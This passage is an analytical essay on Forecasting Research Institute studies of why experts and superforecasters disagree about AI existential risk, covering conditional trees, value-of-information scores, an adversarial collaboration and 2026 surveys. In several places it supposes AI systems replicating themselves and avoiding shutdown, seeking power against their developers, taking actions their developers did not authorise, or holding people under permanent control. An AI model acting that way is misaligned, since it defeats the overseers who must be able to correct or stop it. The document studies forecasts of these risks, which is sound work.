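There is little sign that the exercises reduced the disagreement. The reviewers answered only once, and Carlsmith changed his mind only a little after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. The builders of the 2023 model remarked that AI experts often give probabilities as far apart as 15% and 80% for the same event, which two meteorologists forecasting rain would rarely do. They thought any decision based on an average of such answers would be hard to defend.

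Carlsmith chose his premises to set out an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute instead looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewee then named an event, typically around 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate. Next, the interviewee imagined that the event had happened and named a later one, and then a third. The answers form a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

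Most of the suggested events were too vague to check, so a team of writers turned them into 75 forecasting questions. For example, one expert had suggested the arrival of an advanced, planning, strategically aware AI, as Carlsmith defines it. The writers asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. This question will have a clear answer, but it will depend on Carlsmith's opinion.

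A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. Call the catastrophe U and the event in the question C. The value of information is the average distance the forecast would move:

value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. It is zero if the answer changes nothing and highest for a question whose answer reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The institute divides by this maximum because someone who says 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove than someone who says 20%.

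*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. These are noticeable changes, but the question of whether an AI will show this ability scores only about 2% of the maximum.

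Eight superforecasters first gave one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions, to narrow them to a shortlist. They and eleven experts then considered the shortlist more carefully, although only four to six experts saw each question. A later survey added a few more questions for the superforecasters. The table gives average scores, as a percentage of the maximum, for five questions that one group or the other rated highly.

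| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
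| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The experts learned most from questions about alignment, and the superforecasters from questions about visible harm. But the samples were so small that McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores. Most of the 3.6% in the second row came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a probability of only 0.5% but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's 0.1% estimate came from scenarios in which the event happens. The other superforecasters thought the event was much more likely and, on average, would hardly change their estimates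 if it happened.

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That is encouraging, but the websites don't choose questions to be informative in this way.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to consider four of the best questions together, which makes sixteen possible combinations of answers. The seven who replied would become about 11 times as worried if all four events happened, and about a third as worried if none did. Their average starting estimate was 0.94%, so even the worst combination would raise it only to about 10%, still below the experts' starting average of 17%.

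### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which it asked a sceptical camp and a concerned camp to look for such questions together. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned camp was made up of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

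Participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a call with someone from the other camp in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. This largely answers the complaint that the institute's earlier tournament involved hardly any debate.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
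|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. That excludes some outcomes Carlsmith worried about, such as people surviving under permanent AI control. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they moved some probability from catastrophe to that kind of takeover.

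Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. So even the modest convergence in the table is weak evidence that argument changes people's forecasts.

The camps seem to have understood each other fairly well. At the end, both listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed one omission. The concerned camp's first argument for its own view was that many things must go right for humanity to avoid extinction, and the sceptics left this out when they listed that camp's best arguments. The sceptics' first argument for their own view was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Soares and Carlsmith were likewise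 divided over what happens by default. The sceptics may have missed the concerned camp's argument or found it unpersuasive, and only one concerned participant appears to have put it in those words.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes that future events would settle, mostly by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and longer forecasts on four. The question that would do most to bring the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off when operating in the outside world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

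Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 possible pairs by how much the question would help. They illustrate its effect with the middle pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Testers find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
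| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find the abilities, Blake hardly moves, Yael becomes more worried and the gap grows. If they don't, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks. To average the two cases, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities for the test result using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

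The gap therefore shrinks by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a final gap of 21.48 points. They apparently measured the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it falls by 5.35%, and then reduced the original gap of 22.7 points by that percentage.

Even this one point depends on whose probability we use for the worrying test result. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap is still 22.7 points, because her average estimate after the test is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as before it. If a consistent forecaster expected new evidence to lower their estimate on average, they would lower it now. With Blake's 15%, the gap closes by 1.8 points. The expected convergence comes entirely from Blake thinking the worrying result less likely than Yael does.

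The same rule applies to the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise their estimate to 1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the testers found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding.

A large disagreement can still have a near-term crux. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. But Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would agree almost completely. The institute's method would have detected a question like this, but none of the questions the participants tried would have narrowed the gap nearly as much. The camps' disagreement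 therefore doesn't seem to depend much on any single pre-2030 event they considered. A combination of events might explain more of it, but the project didn't test combinations.

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned camp from leading alignment researchers becoming less so. These answers show whom each camp trusts, but not what evidence would persuade those people. The median person in each camp would learn nothing from several popular topics, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

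### What the camps expected later

The camps agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

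Much of the disagreement therefore concerns the period between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people. They expected society to respond to danger and thought it would stay very difficult to kill everyone. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

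The camps' forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years were much closer together. A model that stops in 2070 or 2100 makes a disagreement about timing look like one about whether AI is dangerous.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two camps differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned camp started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the online summary suggested that people who predict a break with the past inevitably need longer arguments than people who don't. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a very bad sign for this one. The second reader has a point, but the later check of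 the tournament's short-range questions weakens it, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them.

### The oil platforms off Santa Barbara

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the builders of the 2023 model say that modelling has ended bitter disputes in other fields. Their main example is Rigs-to-Reefs, a project to decide what to do with huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. They report that environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen, government agencies and others had been deadlocked for decades until a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Twenty of the 22 organisations then agreed on the same plan, which the California legislature passed into law almost unanimously.

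This account comes from the modellers, who chose the success as an example, and it doesn't show what the organisations would have done without a model. Even if the model led to the success, the problem differed from AI catastrophe in important ways.

The organisations had to agree on a plan rather than a probability, so two of them could have disagreed about how many fish would live around a sunken platform and still preferred the same plan. Carlsmith's model contains no plans to choose between, so its users can only agree or disagree about numbers. The platforms also already existed, so people could inspect them and cost each option, whereas nobody can inspect an AI system from 2060.

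A closer equivalent for AI would list possible policies and calculate how each performs under each expert's numbers. Comments from sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hint that agreement might be easier to reach that way. One thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. Another said that sceptics also considered 1% a high risk. People who hold that view can agree on precautions without first settling the probability.

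### Which premises newer evidence affects

More capable AI agents and growing demand for them are evidence for Carlsmith's premises about timelines and incentives, but many forecasters already gave these premises high probabilities. In May 2023 the larger group of superforecasters gave them medians of 80% and 90%. If both rose to 100% and nothing else changed, the product of the group's medians would rise only from about 0.2% to 0.3%. Wallace gave the timelines premise 10%, so raising it to 100% would increase his total tenfold.

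When an agent does something its developer or tester did not authorise, the incident is evidence about alignment difficulty, but much weaker evidence about high-impact failures. A break-in that costs $10 million is a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which is still only about 2% of the threshold, and crimes that people commit with AI don't count towards the premise about high-impact failures.

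People may also draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. Some concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said that evidence of dangerous abilities would make them more worried, because powerful AI would seem closer. Others would be less worried, because the testers had caught the problem early. One sceptic noted that the abilities might be barely present and that their discovery would lead people to build stronger safeguards. A modeller would need separate nodes for the danger and the response to distinguish these reactions.

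The disempowerment premise depends on whether people act in time, and their response is now easier to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An optimist can point out that a company and a government acted without waiting for a trillion-dollar disaster, but a pessimist can reply that the government acted only after the models' release and restricted only foreign users.

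### What forecasters thought in 2026

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

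| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The pace of progress matters to these experts, but it can't account for the largest disagreements about AI risk. If two people accepted both figures for 2100, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates would be 2% and 10%, a fivefold gap. The medians of the two camps in the adversarial collaboration ended more than 160-fold apart. Their question was about extinction or permanent collapse, so the comparison is rough, but most of a gap that size must come from what people expect to happen after powerful AI arrives.

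The panel's experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. But most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and the threshold for deaths was low, so these forecasts provide little evidence about power-seeking AI.

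In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would lead governments to impose protective rules before a much larger one could happen. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
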